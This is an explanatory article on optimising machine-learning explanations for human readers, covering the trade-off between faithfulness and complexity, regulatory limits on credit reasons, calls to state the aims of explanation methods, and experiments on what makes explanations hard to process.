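# Optimising machine-learning explanations for human readers, and choosing what to optimise

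## What does it mean to optimise an explanation for a human reader?

Machine-learning models turn an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into an output, such as a credit score or a label. They do this using numbers that training has adjusted to fit data. A small model may have five or ten of these numbers, few enough for a person to read them all. A large neural network has billions, too many for anyone to read. Yet a doctor acting on a diagnosis, an applicant contesting a refusal and an engineer looking for faults all have reason to ask how the model works.

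An explanation is anything that conveys to a reader how a model behaves or why it gave a particular output. It may be a list of rules, a set of weights or a paragraph of text. Using it takes time, memory and effort, all of which are limited. One line of interpretability research therefore treats explanation as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the explanation that best balances faithfulness to the model against work for the reader, though most of the difficulty lies in deciding what "best" means.

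### Readable models and explanations after the fact

A developer can restrict training to models of simple form, such as a short decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in a prediction. Researchers call the result an interpretable model, and it serves as its own explanation. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) write this case as E(f) = f in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of how the field defines the properties of explanations. Alternatively, the developer can train whatever model predicts best and use a separate method to explain it afterwards. The result, called a post-hoc explanation, is separate from the model and can misdescribe it.

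Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, think this risk serious enough that one should look for a readable model before explaining an unreadable one. One of their main examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending that influences parole, bail and sentencing decisions across the United States. COMPAS can require more than 130 variables, and it seems no more accurate, they report, than a very small decision tree that uses a couple of them. They also hold that the news organisation ProPublica went wrong by explaining it through an approximation. Race was important in the approximation, and ProPublica took it to be important in COMPAS itself. (How COMPAS does depend on race is still unclear, they add.)

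Pruning a decision tree to simplify it may make its predictions worse. Shortening a post-hoc explanation doesn't change the model's predictions, but it leaves the reader with a worse understanding of the model. Rudin and colleagues accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy, but they see no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

Many post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its influence on the output. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), produces them for any model. To explain the label on a piece of text, LIME makes many copies with random words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In one test, a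 model sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The few weighted words in LIME's explanation of a single prediction exposed a fault that the accuracy figure did not reveal. They included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

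An explanation like this is useful only if it has some faithfulness, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model does, even where the model is wrong. A bad model can therefore have a faithful explanation. In *Evolving Explanations* (2026), the models are formulas that a search program fitted to data, and the explanations are descriptions in ordinary language. On one artificial dataset, the formulas were poor, accounting for as little as 12% of the variation in the data, but 90% of the explanation runs still converged on an accurate description of the formula. Ribeiro and colleagues note that perfect faithfulness often requires a complete description of the model, which the reader could not read to begin with.

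Using an explanation takes a reader time, memory and effort. A computer cannot calculate these from the explanation alone, so most methods rely on an easily computed proxy. The usual proxy is complexity, or how much the explanation contains, counted in features, rules or bits. (For attributions, low complexity is called sparsity.) Subhash and colleagues define complexity by the mental effort an explanation demands, but report that the formulas in the literature measure size in one form or another.

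### The objective, on a model with four terms

Put the two sides together and the task is to choose the explanation E that minimises

> unfaithfulness(E) + λ × processing cost(E)

A quantity that a method minimises or maximises in this way is called its objective. The trade-off weight, λ (lambda), sets how much unfaithfulness one will accept to save the reader one unit of effort. At λ = 0 the reader's effort is ignored, so no explanation scores better than a full copy of the model. As λ rises, the best explanation gets shorter, until eventually it is empty.

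The effect appears in a model small enough to check by hand, which computes 4a + 2b + c + 0.5d from four independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An explanation keeps the k terms with the largest weights and drops the rest. Unfaithfulness is the average squared difference between the model's output and the output a reader would predict from the explanation, and k measures the reader's effort. Since the features are independent, each dropped term adds the square of its weight to the unfaithfulness: 16 for a, 4 for b, 1 for c and 0.25 for d.

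| k | Explanation | Squared error | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | 21.25 | 21.25 | 21.25 | 21.25 |
| 1 | 4a | 5.25 | 5.75 | 7.25 | **10.25** |
| 2 | 4a + 2b | 1.25 | 2.25 | **5.25** | 11.25 |
| 3 | 4a + 2b + 1c | 0.25 | **1.75** | 6.25 | 15.25 |
| 4 | 4a + 2b + 1c + 0.5d | 0 | 2 | 8 | 20 |

The best explanation has three terms when λ = 0.5, two when λ = 2, and one when λ = 5. It includes each term whose squared weight exceeds λ, so any λ between 1 and 4 gives the two-term explanation, and any λ above 16 gives an explanation with no terms.

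### The same trade as a limit or as a prior

Many methods replace λ with a limit and look for the most faithful explanation with at most k items. In the example, a limit of two gives 4a + 2b, the same result as λ = 2. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote LIME's objective as a sum of unfaithfulness and complexity, but for text they set the complexity term to infinity for any explanation of more than K words, which turns the penalty into a limit. They suggested that K could be "as big as the user can handle", but kept it constant in their experiments and left other values to later work. Ten years later, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) also limits each explanation to k features. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) puts faithfulness first. It starts with the simple models that approximate the original nearly as well as the best candidate, then accepts as explanations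 those whose complexity is below a threshold.

Limits and penalties can select different explanations. Suppose two features are useful mainly in combination, so that the error is 10 with neither, 9 with one and 0 with both. With a penalty of λ per feature, no value of λ makes a one-feature explanation the best choice. Below 5 it is best to show both features, and above 5 it is best to show neither. A limit of one feature, however, selects a one-feature explanation, which takes the reader some effort and tells them almost nothing. Rudin and colleagues write a general formula for interpretable models that includes both a penalty multiplied by a constant C and a hard constraint. They would set C either by the trade-off the user wants or by cross-validation, which tries different values and checks predictions on held-out data. Cross-validation is quite different from asking what the user wants,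 because it finds the C that predicts well without involving a reader.

The law also sets such limits. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers*, an agency that supplies a credit score must list, in order of importance, no more than four key factors that lowered it, with one exception for the number of recent credit enquiries. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on refusals of credit, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It also requires that the reasons accurately describe the factors the lender actually used. This is very close to the constraint form of the objective, in which an explanation should be as faithful as possible within a limit of about four items.

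The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with the opposite extreme in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment, and she wanted to know how the assessment worked. The court held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would qualify, which rules out λ = 0 in the objective. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

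Bayesian statistics supplies another way to write the trade. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, look for the model M that maximises

> p(X | M) × p(M)

where p(X | M) measures how well M accounts for the data X, and p(M) is a prior, a weight that M carries before anyone consults the data. They give a higher prior to models that people find easier to use. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, with misfit on one side and cost on the other, and the familiar objective reappears. If the probability of the data in the four-term example falls off as e to the power of minus the squared error, then λ = 2 amounts to a prior on which every extra term makes an explanation about 7.4 times less probable from the start. Statisticians have long used the equivalence. A common penalty on the absolute size of a regression's weights, which pushes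 many of them to zero, is the same thing as a particular prior that favours small weights.

The word "prior" can mislead here, because a prior usually expresses a belief about what is true, and being easy to read doesn't make a short account of a neural network more likely to be true. Lage and colleagues say explicitly that their prior measures human interpretability. They base it on how quickly people can work out a model's prediction, so it reflects something about readers.

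### What the model leaves open

The model, 4a + 2b + 1c + 0.5d, is the same in every column of the table and only λ changes, so you can't work out which column to use by studying the model. The choice depends on how much a reader's attention is worth for the task at hand. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, accept this and let the user choose. Their objective is a weighted sum of several measurable properties, such as faithfulness and complexity, each with its own adjustable λ.

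The choice of how to measure a reader's effort is equally open. Suppose b is a technical ratio that takes a reader ten times as long to grasp as each of the other features. At λ = 0.5, including b now adds 5 to the penalty for effort and reduces the error by only 4, so b drops out. Including c still adds 0.5 and reduces the error by 1, so c stays. By this measure, the best explanation becomes 4a + 1c, even though it omits the second-largest influence in the model.

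Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, tried something close to this with readers. They asked people to rate how understandable each feature was in two datasets, one about telecom customers who switch provider and one about bodily signs of smoking. Then they trained some models on the five most informative features and others on the five most understandable features from a longer list of informative ones. Both kinds of explanation used the same number of features, but readers who saw them side by side preferred the ones built on understandable features more often than chance would produce. When people rated the explanations singly, those explanations also scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that this way of counting improves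 an explanation is therefore still thin, though it is enough to show that two sets of five features should not always count the same. Rudin and colleagues make a related point about images, where hardly anyone would call a classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

Unfaithfulness can also be measured in more than one way. If we use the square root of the error, which is in the same units as the output, λ = 2 selects one term instead of two. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how different formulas for faithfulness come to rank the same explanations differently. The credit rules leave a similar choice open. A lender who will give four reasons must still decide which four were the main ones. Under the CFPB's guidance, the lender can compare the applicant with those who barely passed or with all applicants, or use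 any other method that gives substantially similar results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scan study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, treats an explanation as a simpler model used to answer chosen questions about a larger one. Someone has to choose the questions, the permitted forms of explanation and the measure of error. A network has no single correct explanation until those choices are made. Finding the best one is then an objective problem, though several may tie. In the example, once someone has set λ = 2 and counted each term as one unit of complexity, 4a + 2b is the correct answer. The paper acknowledges that a researcher could make the choices that favour a preferred explanation, and it recommends disclosing them so that readers can treat them as assumptions. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim called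 for more rigour of this general kind in 2017.

Discussions of what makes a "good explanation" often conflate questions that need different evidence. One is how much people can process, which depends on memory and attention and can be tested in experiments with readers. Another is what an explanation loses when it gets shorter. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) observes that simpler stand-ins for a model are often less faithful to it. Once we choose a measure, we can calculate this loss without readers. The loss was 1.25 for two terms out of four.

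Deciding which losses matter is harder, because it depends on what the reader will do with the explanation. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The applicant will act on every item in the explanation, so a false item does harm, and a long list may go unread. The scientist has time to read a long list and can weed out false leads, but doesn't want to miss a true one. In the four-term model, leaving out 0.5d adds the least error, and a reader who wants a rough forecast doesn't need that term. But if d records an applicant's race and the reader is a regulator checking for discrimination, the explanation must include it.

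## Why should researchers say first what an explanation is meant to optimise?

Since readers such as the regulator and the forecaster need different explanations of the same model, several researchers conclude that anyone who proposes a way of explaining models should first say what the explanations are for. They argue that the word "interpretable" covers several quantities, and that an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. The designers of any method favour some of these quantities over others, whether or not they say so. If they don't, nobody can tell whether two methods really disagree, or whether a new one improves on an old one. These researchers therefore think designers should state their aim and then test whether their explanations meet it.

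### One word for several quantities

Ten years ago, papers often called a model interpretable without defining the term. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded from the literature that researchers shared no definition, even an unwritten one. Some wanted interpretability so that they could trust a model, and others wanted to find causes, check for discrimination or know whether the model would work in new conditions.

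These aims can conflict. Lipton cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A reader who wants accurate predictions about past patients has no reason to object to it. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care would withhold the treatment that had kept asthma patients alive.

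Lipton found the same variety in what people meant by a readable model. They might mean that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each input and weight has a plain meaning, or that we understand the training procedure well enough to prove it will reach a single solution. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, do better than deep networks on the last. But nobody can work through a linear model with thousands of inputs by hand, and if engineers have heavily processed the inputs, the weights may mean nothing to a reader. Lipton concluded that a claim about interpretability needs a specific definition before it means anything.

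*Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, a 2026 position paper, disputes this starting point and holds that the field has one target, the causal structure of reality. That would give everyone a common standard, but it is the wrong one for some readers. For example, the CFPB's guidance requires a lender to give the factors it actually used, even if they have no effect on whether people repay. Researchers who knew the causes would also still have to decide how many of them to show, and to whom.

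### The choices inside a method

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular attribution methods, including LIME, all fit a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a given input. The methods differ only in how they define that neighbourhood and how they measure the misfit.

These differences can matter a lot. Suppose a model squares its single input, and the input is 3. The method called Vanilla Gradients takes the slope at that input, which is 6. Integrated Gradients averages the slope from a baseline, here 0, up to the input, and gets 3. Both numbers are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The slope of 6 is the better guide to what happens if the input rises to 3.1, since it predicts an output of 9.6 and the true output is 9.61. The average slope of 3 is better for explaining why the output is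 9 instead of 0, because multiplying it by the input, as Integrated Gradients usually does, gives exactly 9, while multiplying 6 by the input gives 18.

Han and colleagues turn the point into what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of a given form could achieve across all inputs. However well an explanation of that form fits the model in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. If the model is simple enough to take that form, d is 0 and the theorem sets no meaningful limit. Otherwise, they write, the search for a best explanation is "futile" until someone specifies the neighbourhood.

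A more basic choice is whether the explanation should describe the model or the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also varies with age, so a good model gives age a substantial weight to correct the blood-pressure reading. An engineer needs to see that weight to decide which inputs the model can do without, but a doctor would be wrong to take it as a sign that older people are more likely to have the disease.

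Variables like age in this example are called suppressors, and Haufe and colleagues report that LIME and many other popular methods attribute importance to them. A common test of faithfulness removes a feature and checks whether the model's performance drops. Removing a suppressor lowers performance, so the attribution passes the test. Models simple enough to read directly have the same problem, since readers can misread the weight on age.

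They also argue that LIME is circular because its inventors never defined which features it should highlight and instead let the algorithm decide. This seems slightly harsh, because LIME does have an explicit objective. But that objective doesn't establish what a reader may conclude from the weights, which is what the doctor in the example needs to know.

### Results that don't add up

When the aims stay unstated, it becomes hard to know what to make of a conflict between methods. Conflicts are common. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which 84% of practitioners had met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The same researchers compared how different methods rank features by importance, and according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) they found median correlations below 0.5 between methods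 that people widely treat as interchangeable. (Identical rankings would give 1.)

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that most of these conflicts are uninformative because the methods compute different quantities, as with the 6 and the 3 above. It recommends reporting a substantive disagreement only if both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, use the same baseline, and treat missing features alike, and neither has a large approximation error. Readers can't check these conditions if a paper leaves out the settings.

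Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we can judge a method only if someone has specified beforehand what it should explain, to whom and why. Naming the audience isn't enough, because the same reader can need different explanations for different purposes. A loan applicant may want to know why the bank refused her and, if she is interested in machine learning, how the system works inside. Buchholz criticises European data protection law and the draft AI Act for demanding transparency without specifying its purpose in this detail.

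### Matching the test to the claim

Stating an aim is of limited use if nobody checks whether the explanation achieves it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, thought that researchers were relying on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". That notion can't settle whether a model that uses few features is more interpretable than one that compares each case with a few typical examples. They distinguished three kinds of evaluation:

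- Application-grounded evaluation puts the explanation to its real use. If it is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, then doctors diagnose patients with it, and the researchers measure how well they do. An important comparison is with explanations written by people.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to be different (counterfactual simulation). Lay people can take part, which makes these studies cheaper and larger.
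- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It scores explanations by a computed proxy, such as the number of features.

Each kind of evaluation supports a different claim. A proxy can show that one method produces shorter explanations than another, but not that doctors make fewer mistakes with them. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore think proxies are most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them, and they ask that the evaluation match the claim. They also suspected that different tasks need different explanations, which later experiments have examined. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concentrated on how to run studies whose claims could turn out false.

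### What researchers do in practice

Nine years after Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argued that the field still invents methods before settling what they should achieve. Their position paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, appeared at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It criticises post-hoc methods that are supposed to be useful to someone, but doesn't call for researchers to stop developing methods. It exempts research that studies the insides of models purely to understand them.

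For evidence, the team surveyed 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, in 2023 and 2024, though the detailed results also include ICLR 2025. They selected papers by keywords in the abstract, then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, discard irrelevant ones and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each remaining paper claimed to do. They did the same with smaller sets of papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and ACL, a language-processing conference.

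| Papers that claim to | Three main conferences | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a new method as their main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| Define interpretability or explainability formally | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| Run a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |

To check the labels, the team answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand, each about one paper, and agreed with the model on 22 (88%). Because the sample is so small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The check also pools all the questions, so we don't know how accurate the labels are for any particular question. This uncertainty matters most for the small percentages. If the model wrongly answered yes for about one paper in nine, the reported figure would be 11% even if the true figure were zero. The model could also have missed many real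 cases. The finding that most papers propose new methods is much less likely to be overturned by such errors.

Another weakness of the 11% for formal definitions is that it counts only papers that define interpretability or explainability itself in mathematical terms. Moshkovitz and colleagues just ask researchers to state the concrete problem, including what they are explaining and to whom, and say the statement need not be purely mathematical. Their example of good practice is the counterfactual explanation, which looks for the smallest change to an input that would reverse the output. A paper could state that aim exactly and still count as having no formal definition. The language model also labelled about half of the papers as mainly about models that are readable by design, which the criticism doesn't target. So the survey shows that few papers define the general concept, but not how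 many state a precise aim of their own.

There is better evidence that user studies are scarce. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a much wider literature and found such studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. This figure is probably too low, because their search would miss any user study not mentioned in a paper's title or abstract. An earlier review they cite found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences tested explanations on users. The estimates differ nearly thirtyfold, but none is above about 20%. Some of the studies are also uninformative. Suh and colleagues report that some simply asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable.

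Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. They excluded nine of the 43 respondents because those nine had used only readable models, which left 34. Fifteen of the 34 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight hadn't checked whether their explanations were correct, and most of those eight had assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. More people chose a method because it was easy to implement (18) or popular (16) than because rigorous research supported it (10). The 24 who used feature attribution named 16 techniques.

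This is weak evidence about industry, since about 71% of the 34 respondents worked in academia and only about 18% in companies. People who liked explanation methods may also have been more willing to answer. Of the 34, 26 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, which seems at odds with the paper's opening claim that explanations rarely influence real work. The team responds that earlier research found practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The same may be true here, but we can't tell from a survey of opinions.

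### Three objections to putting aims first

Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the field is too young for foundations. According to this objection, many existing methods are broken, so building a theory on them could waste effort, and it might be better to drop them and try others. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests, not theorems about today's methods. These goals and tests would apply to future methods too, and would help researchers decide what to drop.

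Another objection is that a rough empirical method may help a practitioner with a faulty model this week, while foundational work could take years. The paper's reply is that clear principles may eventually lead to larger advances and spare researchers unproductive work, but it has little evidence for this prediction. Researchers also seem able to do both, since writing down the fault they are looking for takes an afternoon.

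Finally, consensus might emerge from the methods themselves, as it did in deep learning, where working systems came long before any theory of why they worked. The authors answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could measure whether predictions were improving, and explanation research has no such signal. This is their best reply, but it supports something more modest than a general theory of explanation. Deep learning got by without a definition of intelligence. What it had was particular tasks with agreed scores, and that is close to what the authors recommend elsewhere, when they suggest using an automated measure only after showing that it predicts how well people do a specific task. (Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have also turned to proxy tasks.)

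### Can the aim of an explanation be written down?

Doshi-Velez and Kim's account of why we need explanations raises a harder difficulty. They say the need comes from incompleteness, meaning that part of what we want is missing from the formal statement of the problem. This differs from uncertainty, which we can measure. We may be unsure where a missile is, for instance, but we can calculate how unsure we are. We can't do that for a consideration that nobody has put into the formula. For example, a clinical system might be built to control cholesterol but ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. Similarly, no one can list every way a complex system might fail, and a lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode.

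Lipton thought that interpretations serve goals "we deem important but struggle to model formally". Doshi-Velez and Kim note that where researchers formalised a goal, as some did for fairness and privacy, rigorous work followed "without the need for interpretability".

Anyone who wants to optimise explanations seems to face a dilemma. If we can write down what a lending model ought to do, we can test the model against that and skip the explanation. If we can't, then it seems we can't write down what a good explanation would achieve either, because the explanation was meant to help with the goal we couldn't state.

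The second half of the dilemma doesn't necessarily follow, because the reader can supply a goal that the explanation doesn't contain. Many people who couldn't define fairness would still recognise an unfair rule. When LIME showed that a classifier was using the word "Posting" to detect atheism, people could see the fault without a prior list of forbidden words. Researchers do have to specify the reader's task. For example, they could plant a fault in a model, give people the explanation and ten minutes to find the fault, and count how many succeed. This would give an exact score even though the readers have only an inexact sense of what counts as a fault.

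A task is easiest to formalise where explanations are least needed. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a range of questions about self-driving cars, from general curiosity about how the cars make decisions, which is too vague to score, to a specific list of scenarios, such as sensor readings that make the car leave the road by 10 centimetres. The list is easy to specify, but an engineer who had it could run the scenarios and wouldn't need an explanation. Planted faults are a compromise, since the experimenter knows the answer and the reader doesn't. But they only cover faults that somebody thought to plant, and researchers would need experiments, not a better definition, to learn whether readers who find those faults will also find the ones nobody thought of.

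Haufe and colleagues give an example of a narrow task that researchers have formalised well. The task is to find the smallest intervention in a rejected loan applicant's circumstances that would reverse the bank's decision. Karimi and colleagues wrote this as an optimisation problem over a causal model of how those circumstances affect one another. They showed that solving it in general requires perfect knowledge of the causal model, which is rarely available and can't be obtained from observational data alone. This is a strong argument for stating aims precisely, because a vaguer request for "actionable explanations" would have hidden the difficulty.

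Yet even a perfect solution might change only the model's answer. If the bank's model relies on something that correlates with repayment without causing it, the applicant can change that, get the loan and be no more likely to repay it. Whether this is a failure depends on what the explanation was meant to do for her, which the formula doesn't specify. Haufe and colleagues concede that we can't readily prove a formalisation correct, and suggest that specialists and the people affected work it out together. Lipton saw a worse possibility, that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy their audience could end up with plausible but misleading ones. Stating an objective doesn't prevent this, particularly if the objective is reader satisfaction.

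## What makes an explanation hard for a person to process?

Most methods judge how hard an explanation is to process by counting its items, so a rule the reader can skip counts as much as one they have to work through. Psychology gives reasons to doubt this measure, and several teams have timed or tested people to find out what slows them down.

### How much can a person hold in mind?

Working memory keeps a small amount of information available while a person thinks, such as the running total in a sum. The best-known estimate of its size, seven items, comes from Miller (1956), *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. The first half of that paper is about a different limit, on how many values of a simple quality people can reliably identify. In one experiment, listeners identified tones by number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but made many mistakes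 with fourteen. However many tones there were, listeners could sort them reliably into no more than about six classes. The average for loudness, saltiness, line length and other simple qualities was about 6.5. People can also repeat back about seven digits, but Miller suspected that the resemblance between the two numbers was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

Miller also argued that people stretch these limits by recoding what they see into chunks, groups they handle as single units. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to most readers, but three to someone who recognises the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA. The number of chunks in a text therefore depends on what the reader already knows.

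In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan later treated seven as a rough estimate and put the real limit at three to five chunks. In his analysis, this limit appears when people are prevented from rehearsing or grouping the items. Otherwise, someone who recalls seven digits may be holding only three or four groups. In an experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who couldn't rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair of words.

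The limit on working memory also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports that people can hold around eight digits, nearly six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure this limit.

### What carries over to reading an explanation

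These memory experiments suggest that a reader can combine only a few things at once while working something out. They don't show that an explanation should contain at most four items, or at most seven, because participants had to answer after the material had gone, while someone reading an explanation can usually look back at it. An applicant doesn't have to memorise a credit letter, for example, so Cowan's four chunks don't by themselves support the credit rules' figure of four reasons.

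Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, helps separate these two ideas. Sweller argued that students who use up their working memory on solving a problem have little left for learning the general pattern behind it. In later versions of the theory, some of the load comes from the material and depends on how many elements the student must consider together. Some comes from the presentation, for instance when a student has to keep moving between a diagram and separate text.

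A reader can work through the earlier model, 4a + 2b + c + 0.5d, one term at a time, keeping only a running total. A fifth term would make the job longer without making any one step much harder. The rule "refuse if a is high and b is low, unless c is greater than d" also uses four features, but the reader has to consider them together. A method that counts features treats the model and the rule as equally hard to process.

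The theory's application to explanations is still an assumption. Sweller was interested in how well students learn, and an applicant reading about one refused loan may not want to learn anything general. To find out what makes explanations hard to use, researchers have to test people on them.

### Timing people as they use rules

The most direct evidence comes from two closely related sets of experiments, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Both used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The reader finds the rule that fits the case and reads off its conclusion. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could change one thing at a time.

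The rules described the tastes of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one example, an alien that is coughing or checking the news counts as "windy", and under a later rule a windy alien should get fruit and grains at the weekend. The reader learns that it is the weekend and the alien is coughing, sees a recommended meal, and has to say whether the meal fits the rules. In a parallel medical version, the aliens had symptoms and the system recommended drugs.

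The researchers varied three features of the rules:

- Size: the list had between two and ten lines, and each conclusion had two or five terms.
- New concepts: there were between one and five concepts like "windy", which the papers call cognitive chunks. Sometimes a concept had a name and a line of its own, and sometimes the rules just spelled it out wherever it applied.
- Repetition: the same condition appeared in fewer or more of the rules.

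Narayanan and colleagues tested only verification, in which people checked a recommendation against the rules. Lage and colleagues added forward simulation, in which people chose a recommendation themselves, and a counterfactual task, in which people said whether changing one fact about the alien would change its satisfaction with the meal or drug. Narayanan and colleagues analysed 452 of the 600 people they recruited online, and Lage and colleagues analysed 367 of 900. Both excluded people mainly for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who could already do the tasks.

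The table gives the estimated number of seconds that each change added to a correct answer.

| Change to the explanation | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicine | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
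| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

In the 2019 experiments, people took more than 20 seconds longer when an explanation had five new concepts instead of one. Increasing its length from two lines to ten added about 9 seconds, and extra repetition added no more than a few. Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts slow people down the most, followed by size and then repetition. However, repetition had no statistically significant effect, and size had one in only one domain, which was medicine according to the paper's table of results but recipes according to its text. They point out that designers of decision sets have worked on reducing the overlap between rules, which amounts to reducing repetition, and suggest that length and new concepts deserve more attention.

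The 2018 results show the same pattern for repetition but don't clearly separate the effect of concepts from that of size. Eight extra lines added 26 to 30 seconds, and four extra concepts added 18 to 34. A difference in the design could also explain part of the gap in 2019. Readers had to use all the new concepts to reach the answer, but they could skip a rule once they saw that it didn't apply. So some of the extra time that seemed to come from a new concept may have come from an extra step in the reasoning. This would fit cognitive load theory, in which elements are hard to process when a person has to consider them together.

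### Why did naming a concept slow people down?

Giving a concept a name slowed people down by 8 to 15 seconds. Both teams had expected it to help, since it replaces a long phrase with a short word. Lage and colleagues suggest that one long line may be easier to process than two short ones, or that definitions make the rules harder to scan.

Miller's account of chunks suggests another explanation. "CIA" works as a chunk because the reader already knows it, whereas nobody in these experiments had used "windy" to mean coughing or checking the news before. The named concepts in the 2019 rules appeared only twice after their definitions, and the next question was about a different alien. Readers therefore had to learn each concept but had almost no chance to benefit from knowing it. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by Schmid and others, in which intermediate concepts sometimes made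 people faster when they recognised them. A doctor who reads explanations from the same system every day might well prefer named concepts, but these experiments didn't test this, because nobody used the same concept for long.

### Slower, but not less accurate

In the 2019 experiments, none of the changes to the explanations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. In the 2018 experiments, the effects were small and not all in the same direction. In the medical version, people made more mistakes as the list got longer, but fewer mistakes as the number of new concepts rose. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty may make people think more slowly and carefully.

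The instructions probably account for much of this. Both teams told people to put accuracy before speed, so most people could deal with a harder explanation by taking longer. When the researchers tried time limits in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply. A hurried reader could therefore get the wrong answer from an explanation that would only slow a patient reader by 20 seconds.

The task also made a large difference. In the experiment on size, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than to do forward simulation, and got more of them wrong. Adding eight lines of rules slowed people down by less than that. But the same kinds of complexity slowed people down in all three tasks, which suggests to Lage and colleagues that there may be general principles for designing explanations.

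*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* found a similar pattern among 22 clinicians who diagnosed lung disease with help from a conversational AI system. The explanation's format was linked to how long they took and how much effort they reported. They found decision trees the least demanding and flowcharts the most. The study detected no effect on diagnostic accuracy, but with so few clinicians it could easily have missed one.

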